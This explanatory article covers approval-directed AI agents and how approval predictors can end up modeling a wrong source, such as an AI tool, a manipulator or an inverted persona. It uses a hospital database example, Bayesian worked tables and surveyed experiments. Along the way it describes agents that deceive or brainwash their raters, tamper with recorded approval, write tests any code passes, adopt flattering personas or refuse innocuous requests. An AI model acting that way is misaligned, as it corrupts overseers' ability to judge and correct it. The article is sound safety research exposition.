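# Predictors that model a different agent than the intended human overseer

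## The overseer, the predictor and the verdict

Some designs for safe artificial intelligence (AI) have a system choose its actions by predicting what a particular human, the overseer, would approve of. The component that makes this prediction, the approval predictor, learns from past verdicts, which are approvals, ratings and comments that somebody recorded after looking at proposed actions. An approval-directed agent takes whichever action it predicts its overseer would rate highest.

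A file of stored verdicts does not by itself show who or what produced them. The overseer may have written them all, software may have filled some in, or a person with an interest in the outcome may have entered them under the overseer's name. A predictor fitted to the file treats some person or process, explicitly or in effect, as having produced it, and that person or process is the predictor's source. Any source other than the intended overseer is a wrong source, and an agent that acts on the predicted verdicts of a wrong source is guided by something other than the overseer's judgment.

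### Arthur and Hugh

Paul Christiano, a researcher who works on making AI systems follow their users' intentions, proposed approval-directed agents in 2014. His essay *Approval directed agents*, on the website Arbital, describes a human, Hugh, and an agent, Arthur. Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give each possible action "if he considered it at length", then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

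Suppose Hugh runs a hospital's computer systems, and the hospital has to move its patient records from an old database to a new one. Arthur could either copy everything in one night and switch the old database off in the morning, or run both databases side by side for a month while each ward checks its own files. Hugh doesn't have to look at either plan. Arthur estimates how Hugh would rate each one, on a scale from 0 to 1, after thinking about it for a few hours, and carries out the plan with the higher estimate.

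Because the rating is hypothetical, one Hugh can oversee many Arthurs, and the imagined Hugh can have more time and more assistants than the real one. But Arthur does only what looks good to both himself and Hugh. He won't play a brilliant chess move if Hugh wouldn't appreciate it even after long consideration. Christiano hoped to loosen this limit by having Hugh rate very small decisions and by letting Arthur advise Hugh on the ratings.

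When Christiano wrote, most people thinking about AI safety assumed that machines would pursue goals, and asked how to make those goals agreeable to humans. Christiano worried that if designers got a goal slightly wrong, the machine would have a reason to hide the mistake, since its users would otherwise correct it. If the hospital told its system to finish the move with the fewest reported errors, the system could succeed by making errors hard to report. Arthur would do that only if he expected Hugh to rate it highly. If Hugh were apathetic and rated plans superficially, Christiano expected Arthur to be lackadaisical rather than actively malicious, and people to notice his faults soon. The design also commits its builders to very little in advance, because in a situation that nobody foresaw, Arthur does what Hugh would most approve of. Hugh's approval also guides any changes to Arthur's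 own design.

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, gives a more recent version of the case, which he takes from the researcher Abram Demski. An agent that maximizes the ratings it will later receive can gain by deceiving or brainwashing the person who gives them. If the person as he is now judges the plans instead, the plan to brainwash him scores badly, because he dislikes it now. But Byrnes notes that a working agent might need billions or trillions of such evaluations, more than any human can supply, so it needs a "learned substitute" for the person. He asks what happens when the substitute's judgments differ from the person's.

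Safety researchers still study approval as a training signal. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained agents on the immediate reward for each step plus an overseer's estimate of how useful the step would prove later, and kept the actual later results out of the training signal. In one experiment, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards the whole sequence, taught the model to write tests that almost any code would pass, but the approval method did not. The overseer's estimate could come from something like a reward model, which is trained on human comparisons to score outputs as the human raters would. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend the method for today's systems, and they say that the agent still has an incentive to manipulate whoever supplies the approval. *An Approach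 to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also concedes that a highly powerful agent could still exploit approval feedback.

### Judgement, entry and record

"Hugh's verdict" on the overnight plan can mean his judgement, his entry or the record. Suppose that if the copy fails halfway, nobody can restore the patients' allergy lists. Given an afternoon, Hugh would find this flaw and conclude that the plan deserves 0.2, which is his judgement. But he is tired, skims the summary and types 0.7, which is his entry. A colleague who has borrowed his login then changes the form to 0.9, and 0.9 becomes the record in the file the predictor learns from.

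Judgement is the least definite of the three. Christiano grants that very long reflection might change people's priorities, or even convince them that they are living in a simulation, and he prefers to ask what Hugh would say after a few hours at his desk under normal conditions. He also saw that the rating Hugh enters can differ from his judgement. Hugh might rate an action highly because he misunderstands it, and an agent could seek out such actions, which earn what the Arbital essay calls "reported approval but not real approval".

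In a follow-up, Arbital's *Concrete approval-directed agents*, Christiano has a human operator score a small random sample of proposed actions while the rest go ahead without review. The dangers he lists include a threat to the operator, which would make him enter a score he does not believe, and an attack on the operator's hardware, which could store a score he never entered.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, put the gap between entry and record into mathematics. Let δ(s, a) be the approval a human gives to action *a* in situation *s*. The agent never sees this number directly. It sees the number after it has passed through a "corruption function", which the agent's own actions may influence. In the simplest case the corruption adds a fixed amount that depends on the situation *s′* to which the action leads:

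observed approval = δ(s, a) + c(s′)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Hugh would enter 0.7 for the careful plan, a month of parallel running, and 0.3 for the careless plan, an overnight copy. Suppose also that the overnight copy disturbs the ratings database and raises every score by 0.5. The database then holds 0.7 for the careful plan and 0.8 for the careless one. A learner that treats these scores as accurate comes to prefer the careless plan, even though Hugh rated the careful one higher. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that many realistic corruptions are messier than a fixed addition.

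Training scores a predictor only against the recorded verdicts. Christiano writes that if Arthur, an agent who learns approval from examples, is clever enough, he will learn that "approval" refers to whatever Hugh "will retroactively input". Even this assumes that the verdict in the training file is the one Hugh input, but a colleague who borrowed his login could have entered it instead.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), makes the same point about prediction in general. It describes a vault that holds a diamond, and a model that predicts what the vault's security camera will show. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the lens, the correct prediction is an image of a diamond, even if the model has inferred that the diamond is gone, because its task is to predict the image. *Conditioning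 Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) uses "camera" more broadly to mean any process that turns events in the world into the data a model learns to predict. For a language model, this includes writing web pages, scraping and filtering them, and converting them into training text. Hugh's camera consists of the rating form, the login, the database and whatever script exports the scores.

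### A poor prediction of Hugh and a good prediction of someone else

An approval predictor can be wrong even when it is modeling Hugh. For example, it may underestimate how much he dislikes downtime and predict a rating of 0.6 for a plan he would rate 0.4. Training on more of his ratings, or using a more capable model, should reduce this kind of error.

The predictor may also mislead because it predicts Hugh very well. Christiano and colleagues consider a model that learns to answer questions about the vault from human labels. One possible result, the "direct translator", reports what the model has inferred about the diamond. Another, the "human simulator", reports what a human would believe after watching the video. If the labellers make no mistakes, both give the same answers to every training question, so the training data cannot distinguish them. If the labellers ever make a mistake,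 training favours the human simulator, because it reproduces the mistake. The human simulator models the right person, including that person's blind spots. In the hospital, it would predict 0.7 for the overnight plan, because Hugh types 0.7 when he is tired.

Learning from the wrong source is a different fault. Suppose the hospital bought a review tool last year that fills in the rating form under Hugh's name and scores plans by how quickly they finish. A predictor may come to estimate the tool's scores almost perfectly. A more capable predictor would estimate them even better, but it would bring Arthur no closer to Hugh's own judgment. Checking the predictor's accuracy against the file cannot reveal the fault either, as long as the tool wrote the file.

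In Arbital's *Act based agents*, Christiano argues that even the vaguest understanding of humans is enough to guess that they would not approve of being killed. This is reassuring if a system roughly predicts Hugh, but not if it accurately predicts a different judge who lacks Hugh's concerns. Researchers disagree about how dangerous prediction errors are. In the follow-up essay, Christiano raised the related possibility that a learning system would reason about being in a simulation, where the "user" behaves quite unlike the real one and may oppose the real user's intentions. He thought it far from clear that this would happen in actual systems.

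Language models are a concrete example, because they learn from text by a great many authors. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that a base model, a language model trained only to predict text, learns to simulate diverse characters, or personas, each with its own traits and aims. Developers then turn the base model into an assistant or a judge through further training, called post-training. The paper argues that post-training elicits and refines one of these personas, the Assistant. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a plainer account of the same idea, compares a conversation with a chatbot to a conversation with a character in a story that the AI generates. If this account is right, a language model asked for Hugh's rating can simulate many characters besides Hugh.

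Three wrong sources matter most for an approval predictor:

- An AI: the predictor estimates the score that another AI system would write in Hugh's place, as with the hospital's review tool.
- A manipulator: the predicted judge chooses words for their effect on the reader and not because he believes them, like a contractor who praises the overnight plan because it would leave him a way into the records.
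- A reversed character, or inverted persona: the predicted judge holds the opposite of the intended values, and gives the highest marks to the plan that loses the most allergy lists.

### What a prompt can supply

The obvious way to keep a language model predicting Hugh is to tell it that Hugh is the judge. This is a form of conditioning, which means fixing some observations and asking what would most likely accompany them. A user can condition a model with a prompt, the text that the model has to continue, and a developer can do it with further training. Either way, the evidence changes the probability of each hypothesis about the world from its prior, the value before the evidence, to its posterior, the value after it. Evidence can also bear on earlier events. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of finding buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, which strongly implies that the treasure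 was already there yesterday. Similarly, a rating on a page is evidence about who wrote it.

A small change to a prompt can greatly change the kind of document a model produces. Hubinger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", and it generated text stating that no single solution exists. When they put "ARC Technical Report" before the same heading, it produced a report that claimed to present a full solution. The researchers could not tell whether this report was the model's best attempt at a solution or only its prediction of what a document with that title would claim.

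Hubinger and colleagues trace the difficulty to a limit on every prompt, which can supply only what a camera could have picked up, not the facts behind it. For example, a prompt can condition on the camera showing a diamond, but it can condition on there being a diamond in the vault only by adding observations that make this likely. They call conditioning on observations in this way an "observation conditional."

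The hospital's prompt might read: "Review of the overnight plan, signed by Hugh, head of systems. Rating:". The signature doesn't establish for the model that Hugh wrote the review. Such reviews also come from deputies who use his template, drafting software, training manuals with an invented Hugh, and people who want a plan approved. The prompt's author may know which Hugh he means, but he can convey this to the model only by adding more text to the prompt.

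He can add a staff number, a date or the address of the hospital's internal site. Each makes some of the alternatives less likely. But such labels are observations too, as Hubinger and colleagues point out, and somebody could have faked them or attached them by mistake. The model still has to infer who wrote the page, and its answer depends on the probability it assigns to each candidate.

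## How a predictor infers who gave a verdict

A predictor doesn't have to settle on one author for a page. It can give every candidate some probability and count each one's likely verdict in proportion. Let *x* stand for everything the predictor has to go on, which in the hospital includes the description of the plan, the heading on the review form and any text around them. Let *v* be a verdict, here simply "approve", and let *s* be a possible source. The probability of the verdict is then a weighted sum over the sources, which statisticians call a mixture:

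P(v | x) = Σₛ P(s | x) × P(v | s, x)

The term P(v | s, x) is the chance that source *s* would approve the plan. The term P(s | x) is that source's weight, the chance that *s* wrote this particular page. Bayes' rule gives the weights:

P(s | x) ∝ P(s) × P(x | s)

Here P(s) is the prior, and P(x | s) is the likelihood, the chance that a page like this one would exist if *s* were the writer. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The predictor multiplies the prior by the likelihood for each source, then divides each product by the sum of the products so the weights add up to 1.

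The likelihood measures how well a source explains the page, regardless of what that source thinks of the plan. A source includes a person's circumstances as well as their identity. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that a capable language model could simulate only the author of a text, because what people write depends on their surroundings. A full account of Hugh as a source would include the time of day, the form in front of him and the people waiting for his answer. The example below omits these details.

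### A worked example

All the numbers here are invented. Before reading the page, the predictor assigns a probability of 0.99 that the verdict came from Hugh, a human reviewer, 0.0099 that it came from an AI system, and 0.0001 that it came from a manipulator. The plan being judged is the overnight copy. Hugh approves such plans 10% of the time, the AI 60% and the manipulator 99%.

Suppose first that the page is an ordinary review form, which fits all three sources equally well. The weights then stay at the priors, and the predicted approval is

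0.99 × 0.10 + 0.0099 × 0.60 + 0.0001 × 0.99 ≈ 0.105

This is very close to Hugh's own 0.10. Now suppose the prompt writer wants a more careful review. Above the space for the rating, he puts a forty-page assessment that checks all two million of the hospital's records and is time-stamped two minutes after the plan arrived. One in a million human reviews looks like that, compared with one in a hundred AI reviews. A manipulator who knew this assessment would win the reader's trust would produce it every time.

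| Source | Prior | Likelihood of the long assessment | Prior × likelihood | Weight | Chance of approving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human (Hugh) | 0.99 | 0.000001 | 0.00000099 | 0.5% | 0.10 |
| AI | 0.0099 | 0.01 | 0.000099 | 49.5% | 0.60 |
| Manipulator | 0.0001 | 1 | 0.0001 | 50% | 0.99 |

Predicted approval rises to about 0.79 only because the weights on Hugh and the AI have changed. The plan and Hugh's opinion of it are the same. Before the predictor read the page, its odds were 100 to 1 in favour of Hugh over the AI. The evidence on the page favours the AI by 10,000 to 1, so the odds are now 100 to 1 in favour of the AI.

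The formula also shows how much a mistake about the source changes the prediction. The gap between the prediction and Hugh's approval rate is the sum of each wrong source's weight times its disagreement with Hugh. For the long assessment, this is 0.495 × 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.89, or about 0.69. If the three sources had instead approved a harmless plan at rates of 0.94, 0.95 and 0.96, the same shift in weights would have moved the prediction only from 0.940 to 0.955. A predictor can therefore be badly wrong about who gave a verdict and still give good answers, as long as the sources agree about the plan in question.

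### Unlikely requests bring unlikely sources

The prediction failed because the prompt's author asked for a page that Hugh would almost never produce. Hubinger and colleagues make the same argument about a user who asks a language model for a full solution to the AI alignment problem, dated one year from now. Such a document may have been written by a deceptive AI to manipulate its readers. That may seem unlikely, but they point out that human researchers are also very unlikely to find the solution within a year. A good predictor has to compare the two probabilities, and the further a request goes beyond what people ordinarily produce, the more likely the stranger explanation becomes relative to the ordinary one.

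More information about the world can lead a model to infer a less ordinary explanation. Suppose a model has to explain why Evan Hubinger moved away from the San Francisco Bay Area. With little information about him, it might infer that he wanted to go home to his family. If it also has the information that he grew up in the Bay Area, it can rule that out and might infer that he left because of an earthquake.

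Mundane explanations compete with the sinister ones, as Hubinger and colleagues concede in a footnote. A model given unusually good alignment research might infer that the whole field is further along than it had predicted, which would limit how strange its predictions become. In the hospital, the long assessment might be the work of a human team that took three months and got the time stamp wrong. If the predictor moves 0.001 of Hugh's prior to this possibility, and one such page in a hundred looks like the long assessment, the human share of the weight rises from 0.5% to about 5%. That share is still small, but adding one mundane hypothesis made it ten times larger, so the outcome depends heavily on which explanations the predictor considers.

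The agent a predictor infers need not appear in its training data. According to Hubinger and colleagues, a predictive model should always give some probability to the existence of a malign superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people and hostile to them. This probability rises when the model is given evidence that humans would be unlikely to produce. The researchers therefore expect models to predict the output of such systems before anyone has built one. A model only needs to be able to represent the possibility that such a system exists and might try to do something dangerous, which people can already do.

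The model also doesn't have to be as capable as the source it imitates. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a human alignment researcher who tries to do exactly what a malign superintelligence would do. He would get many details wrong, but people still shouldn't take his advice. In the hospital example, a mediocre imitation of a manipulator might miss the cleverest way to praise the overnight copy but would still praise it.

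### The floor under a source that can fake anything

Labels such as a staff number can restore some of Hugh's weight against the AI, but not against a manipulator who can fake them, and Hubinger and colleagues turn this into a general limit. Write *m* for a source that can arrange for any observation to appear, so that P(x | m) = 1 for whatever page the user supplies. Bayes' rule then gives

P(m | x) = P(m) × 1 / P(x) ≥ P(m)

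The inequality holds because P(x), the overall probability of the page, can't exceed 1. No page can push the weight of *m*, the manipulator, below its prior, which is 0.0001 in the worked example. This is true even if the page includes a signature, a notary's stamp, or a photograph of Hugh at his desk.

Extra labels can even increase the weight the predictor gives the manipulator relative to Hugh. If half of Hugh's genuine reviews carry a notary's stamp and the manipulator always fakes one, adding a stamp to the page doubles that relative weight. At best, when all of Hugh's reviews carry the label, the relative weight doesn't change.

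A request becomes dangerous once the other sources together would produce the page with a probability below the floor, P(m), because the manipulator then has more than half of the weight. The long assessment is almost exactly at that point, since Hugh and the AI together would produce it with a probability of about 0.0001, the same as the manipulator's prior.

How much this matters depends on the assumption that P(x | m) is 1. A manipulator who could write any page still has to choose one, and his likelihood is close to 1 only if he knows what the user's prompt will be. If a thousand prompts were equally plausible and he could plant a page for just one of them, his likelihood for each would be 0.001 and the floor would drop to 0.0000001. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the floor falls in proportion to the likelihood. They were considering a superintelligent AI that already exists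 and can anticipate its readers. They thought a model's prior that such an AI exists could be quite high by the time predictors are this powerful, if only because nobody can be sure what other AI laboratories have built.

The relevant prior is the model's, not the user's. A user might consider a scenario fairly plausible when the model assigns it a probability near zero. Hubinger and colleagues give nuclear war as an example. A user who conditions on one may unknowingly choose a scenario whose probability is below the floor.

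Users can also fall below the floor gradually by repeatedly feeding the model's output back in as the next prompt. A year's worth of research is less likely to appear overnight than over a year, so each round makes it harder to explain the page as the work of human authors, while the hypothesis that a single faker produced everything stays about as probable as it was.

The risk also grows with the number of ratings. If a predictor draws a source at random for each rating, in proportion to the weights, even the ordinary review form draws the manipulator about once in 10,000 ratings. An agent that needed a billion ratings, as Byrnes supposes, would act on the manipulator's opinion about 100,000 times. This assumes that the draws are independent. If the model is certain whether manipulators are present, and only its users are in doubt, then either all the ratings are affected by manipulators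 or none are. A predictor that reports the weighted average doesn't draw sources at random, but every one of its ratings includes a small share of the manipulator's opinion.

### Why prediction training should lead to this inference

The training objective gives a reason to expect a language model to do something like multiplying priors by likelihoods, even though nobody programs it to. During training, the model assigns probabilities to what comes next, and its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually came. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) gives the standard proof that, for any given page, the average penalty is smallest when the model's probabilities match how often each continuation really follows such a page. If several sources wrote the training pages, these frequencies are exactly the weighted sum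 given above, so a perfect predictor would output the mixture, however it worked inside. The proof does not establish whether a real network gets close to this ideal.

Researchers first applied this idea to language models to explain in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt without further training. The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) credits the Bayesian interpretation to *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* by Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021). Their example is a prompt that reads "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was". A model that continues with "Polish" has inferred that the text lists people with their nationalities. In their theory, a hidden "concept" generates each training document, and the model has to infer the concept to continue the document well.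 The concept corresponds to the source of a verdict.

Xie and colleagues proved that, with enough examples, the right concept outweighs the wrong ones. After *n* examples, the evidence for a wrong concept relative to the right one is exp(n × r), where *r* is the average log-likelihood ratio per example. If *r* settles below zero, the wrong concept's share shrinks exponentially. Suppose each past review in a prompt is twice as likely to come from Hugh as from the hospital's review tool. Ten reviews then favour Hugh by 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1. If the tool filled in the reviews, the evidence would build up for the tool in the same way.

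The proof requires the concepts to be distinguishable, which means each example must provide more information about the concept than the unnatural joins between examples destroy. Where two concepts are too alike for this, Xie and colleagues show that the error stays small, because such concepts also produce similar outputs. This is less reassuring for verdicts than for nationalities, because Hugh and the review tool might give the same verdict on every routine plan in the prompt but different verdicts on the overnight copy, which is unlike those plans. The theorem covers new questions of the same kind as the examples, while an approval predictor may have to predict verdicts on plans of a kind that nobody has rated before.

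More pretraining would not settle such a case. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) argues that both pretraining and uncertainty about the task in the prompt limit a model's performance. If a form could equally well be Hugh's or the tool's, even a perfect model has to split its probability between them.

### Tests on small models

Researchers can test the theory most strictly in artificial worlds where they know the right answer. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) describes the one closest to the problem of verdicts, an encyclopedia whose authors disagree. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article has one author and ten propositions, and nothing on it identifies the author. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000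 of these articles and then had it generate new ones. About 31% of the new articles were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author, and 36% with only an O-type author. Taken together, the generated articles did not express a consistent set of beliefs, but individual articles kept to the viewpoints of particular authors.

The network's internal state also encoded the author's type. A simple linear classifier recovered the type with 98% accuracy from the state at the fifth token (the unit of text the network processes), about five words into an article. When Andreas set the starting state to the average for A-type articles, the network wrote A-type propositions 89% of the time.

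Andreas also describes an earlier experiment with real verdicts, by Radford and colleagues in 2017. They trained a network on the text of 82 million Amazon product reviews without showing it the star ratings. One unit came to track whether the reviewer was pleased, and it predicted positive or negative ratings with 92% accuracy. Fixing the unit at a high or low value changed the tone of the reviews the network wrote. The unit tracked the reviewer's attitude rather than his identity, but the network learned this the same way, because it helped to predict the next piece of text.

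When a model writes a verdict in words, it may settle on a source only as it writes. Andreas points out that a language model starts with no commitment to any set of beliefs, and that each word it samples adds information about the supposed speaker. If it happens to write that rutabagas are sentient, it then has to continue as someone who believes this would. Similarly, if a predicted review of the overnight copy opens with a boast about checking two million records in two minutes, that sentence becomes part of *x*, and the model will then predict the rating that the sort of source who writes such sentences would give.

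Agarwal and colleagues measured how closely a network can match the exact Bayesian answer. In one task, each sequence used a new secret code that paired 20 symbols with 20 others. After seeing some of the pairs, the network had to predict the next one, and the correct answer was to spread its probability evenly over the symbols not yet used. The training set held only 100,000 of the roughly 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible codes, so the network could not succeed by memorising them. A small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, came within 0.0008 nats of the exact answer, on a measure that is zero for a perfect match. Agarwal and colleagues limit their claim to tasks of elimination and step-by-step tracking and exclude general Bayesian model selection. Deciding whether a human or an AI wrote a review looks more like model selection.

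Matching the right answer doesn't prove that a network represents the candidates separately. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) trained small transformers on sequences of rolls, each from one of three loaded dice, without indicating which die was in use. Each die had a characteristic direction inside the network, and the network's state at any moment was close to a blend of the three, in proportions that followed the exact posterior probabilities as the rolls came in. When the researchers replaced these proportions with random ones, the network's predictions moved towards what Bayes' rule would give for the new proportions. The mismatch fell from 0.11 to 0.03 on the same kind of measure that Agarwal and colleagues used. In this case, the weights in the formula correspond to something in the network that an experimenter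 can find and change.

### Unfamiliar sources

Small models do less well with sources that weren't in their training data. Xie and colleagues trained a transformer on only five concepts, and in-context learning failed when the prompts came from other concepts. Yan and colleagues found that training on many more dice produced a second method, in which the network estimated the odds directly from the rolls instead of matching them to a die from its training. The two methods used nearly separate sets of internal directions, and the researchers could damage either one while leaving the other mostly intact.

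Both results bear on the claim that a model can predict a malign superintelligence without having seen one. The networks in these experiments learned only from raw sequences, whereas a language model is also trained on descriptions of manipulators and hostile machines in novels, news reports and safety papers. It could plausibly use those descriptions to model a source it has never observed, but neither experiment tests this.

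A network's state can also fail to separate into a task and a current symbol. Yan and colleagues found this in a transformer trained on sequences with a long string of matched brackets hidden in them. The correct next bracket can depend on one that appeared far back, so no short summary of the recent past was enough to predict it. Yan and colleagues leave open which kinds of natural text are more like the dice and which are more like the brackets.

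### Tests on language models

With real text there is no true posterior to compare against, as Agarwal and colleagues note, so tests on language models are less direct. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, asked whether a model's behaviour at least follows the shape that Bayes' rule predicts. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, yes-or-no questions about whether it would say certain things, such as that it would do whatever it takes to get what it wants. Before each question came up to 128 earlier answers in keeping with one persona, for example a psychopathic or a narcissistic one. Their equation for the model's odds of answering as the persona would is

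log odds = b + γN^(1−α) + a × m

The constant *b* is the persona's prior log odds, *N* is the number of earlier answers, and γ sets how much each answer counts. The last term describes activation steering, in which the experimenter adds a vector of strength *m* to the model's internal state. In the equation, steering has the same effect as changing the prior. The predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's behaviour on data not used to fit the equation. The equation also predicted how many examples would make the persona the more probable one, and the change was often abrupt.

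The formula implies abrupt change. As the log odds build up steadily, the corresponding probability can stay near zero, then climb quickly once the odds approach even. The worked example behaves the same way. If Hugh's chance of writing the long assessment had been one in ten thousand instead of one in a million, he would have kept about a third of the weight.

Yan and colleagues examined the model's internal state on the same kind of persona prompts. With three personas and no statements in the prompt, each persona's share in that state was one third. After 128 statements by one persona, that persona's share had reached 0.95. They call this evidence qualitative because they had no exact posterior to check it against and did not test whether changing the shares would change the model's answers.

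*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) bears more directly on how a model infers who wrote a text. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct wrote one-sentence summaries of 30 news articles in each of 22 personas, then judged, as each persona and as its usual assistant character, whether it had written them. For a panel of ten personas, the paper compared how uncertain the model's predictions were when it read a text as the assistant and when it read it as the persona that wrote it. The more the uncertainty as the assistant exceeded the uncertainty as the persona, the less often the model claimed the text (a correlation of −0.88). This is roughly what one would expect if the model compared how well different authors explain a text. But the model also readily denied writing memorised passages, which it could predict very easily, so its judgments can't depend on ease of prediction alone. The paper offers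 implicit Bayesian inference only as a plausible hypothesis.

### Where the behaviour departs from Bayes' rule

Under Bayes' rule, each independent example should add the same amount to the log odds, but language models give later examples less and less weight. The exponent 1 − α in Bigelow and colleagues' equation accounts for this. With α at one half, for instance, doubling the evidence takes four times as many examples. *Universal priors* (2026) reports a related discount in transformers trained on statistical estimation problems. On sequences longer than those in training, the networks behaved as if they had raised the likelihood to a power below 1, roughly the training length divided by the test length.

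If the predictor applied a discount like this to the worked example by taking the square root of each likelihood, Hugh and the AI would each get about 48% of the weight and the manipulator about 5%, and predicted approval would be 0.38 instead of 0.79. The discount makes a strange source gain weight more slowly, but it also weakens evidence that Hugh did write the page.

The order of the examples also affects accuracy, though it shouldn't if the examples are independent. When Xie and colleagues tested the same four examples in all 24 possible orders, accuracy varied by 10 to 40%. Bigelow and colleagues' equation fits averages over many prompts better than it fits single prompts, so it is a weak guide to any one rating. It also covers only a choice between a persona and its absence, whereas a predictor of verdicts may have to choose among many candidates.

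None of this shows that a large language model represents a list of possible authors. Hubinger and colleagues treat such a model as a predictive model of the world as a working assumption, but they also mention other possibilities, including a loose collection of heuristics. A heuristic that raises the rating whenever a page looks unusually thorough could give the same 0.79 for the long assessment without representing a manipulator. So could a model of a single reviewer who approves 79% of such plans. The predicted rating alone can't distinguish these possibilities, but changing the page while keeping the plan fixed can rule some out. If the rating changes when only the clues about authorship change, the predictor is at least behaving as though it matters who wrote the page.

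## Whether trained language models still infer a source

The argument that a predictor weighs possible authors applies most directly to a base model, which is trained only to predict text. Developers seldom use a base model as a judge without post-training it first. They often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare or rate the model's outputs and further training makes the kind they prefer more likely. If post-training replaces prediction with something else, inferred authors may no longer explain the model's verdicts.

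Hubinger and colleagues' "RLHF conditioning hypothesis" is that a model remains a predictor after RLHF. If this is true, the ratings work like a very long prompt, and the model still predicts text, but only the kind that earns high ratings. Alternatively, training may produce an agent that pursues high ratings or some other goal, and might deceive its raters to achieve it. Hubinger and colleagues consider the hypothesis plausible but uncertain. The Llama chat model whose answers followed Bayes' rule in the persona experiments had already been through post-training, so at least some of the behaviour survives post-training.

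### Ratings as evidence

The mathematical case for the hypothesis comes from Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. They begin with plain reinforcement learning, which counts only the score. If one text scores higher than all others, the best policy is to write that text every time, and this would be so even if the scores captured human preferences perfectly. Developers avoid this collapse by subtracting a penalty for drifting away from the base model. Training then tries to maximize

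average of r(x) − b × D(p, p₀)

Here *x* is a whole text the model might write, whereas earlier it was the page the model was given. The score of that text is r(x), the base model's probability of writing it is p₀(x), and the trained model's probability is p(x). D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(p(x)/p₀(x)) over the texts the trained model writes. It is zero only if the two models give every text the same probability. The weight of the penalty is *b*.

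The best possible trained model is

p(x) = p₀(x) × exp(r(x)/b) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the short proof. If p* stands for the distribution on the right-hand side, the quantity to maximize equals b log Z − b × D(p, p*). Nothing in log Z depends on the trained model, so the maximum comes when D(p, p*) is zero, which means that p is p*.

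This has the form of Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior and exp(r(x)/b) as the likelihood. If the score r(x) is the logarithm of the probability that a rater would approve the text, and *b* is 1, the match is exact. The formula is then p₀(x) × P(approve | x) / Z, the probability that the base model would write x given that the rater approves. Halving *b* squares the probability of approval in the formula, as if two independent raters had approved. Hubinger and colleagues describe the update as infinite when there is no penalty.

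### The same ratings fit several sources

Suppose a base model continues the hospital's review form, and 80% of the reviews it produces are hasty, 15% are careful reviews by a conscientious reviewer, and 5% are by a flatterer, who writes whatever the rater will like (these numbers are invented). The raters give hasty reviews 0. They can't tell the flatterer's reviews from the conscientious reviewer's, so they give both 1.

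| Review | Base model | Score | Trained, b = 0.5 | Trained, b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hasty | 80% | 0 | 35% | under 0.1% |
| Conscientious | 15% | 1 | 49% | 75% |
| Flattering | 5% | 1 | 16% | 25% |

Training gets rid of the hasty reviews, but the conscientious reviewer stays three times as likely as the flatterer because their scores are equal. The base model's prior determines the ratio between sources that the ratings can't separate. The flatterer's share of all reviews grows from 5% to 25%. If the raters gave his reviews 1.1 instead of 1, his share with *b* at 0.1 would be about 48%. More ratings of the same kind wouldn't help. The raters would have to see cases in which the flatterer and the conscientious reviewer write different things, and notice the difference.

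Hubinger and colleagues describe this ambiguity for a model trained to be helpful. High ratings fit the conditions "This is a very helpful AI" and "This is an AI pretending to be helpful" equally well. Some rewards correspond to a clear condition. For example, a reward of 1 whenever a cat appears in the camera frame, and 0 otherwise, amounts to conditioning on a cat being in the frame. The condition is much less clear when the reward is for pictures that people find beautiful. The model might learn to predict a more beautiful world, the taste of one particular rater, or a sycophantic person who wants the rater's approval.

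### Where practice departs from the formula

The formula describes the distribution that ideal training would reach, but a real network may be unable to represent it, or may never reach it. Korbak and colleagues also mention a regularity that their account doesn't explain. In RLHF experiments at Anthropic, the average reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence.

Many developers don't use the penalty as the formula requires, and some instead stop training once the model has drifted a certain distance. In an experiment by Gao and colleagues, an explicit penalty raised the measured reward for a given amount of drift but not the true reward. Hubinger and colleagues infer from this that the choice between an explicit penalty and early stopping may matter little, though they don't think the proof covers early stopping.

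RLHF models also lose variety, which the formula doesn't predict. Once a model has found a style of answer that earns high reward, it often produces that style and not others that would do as well. One model that developers had trained to avoid harm refused even innocuous requests. Hubinger and colleagues attribute this to RLHF penalizing a model for writing things that people would reject but hardly at all for leaving things out. Pretraining instead penalizes a model for giving low probability to things people write, so the model spreads its probability widely, even over text that nobody would write. They add that the narrowing under RLHF could be an advantage in a model meant to predict humans.

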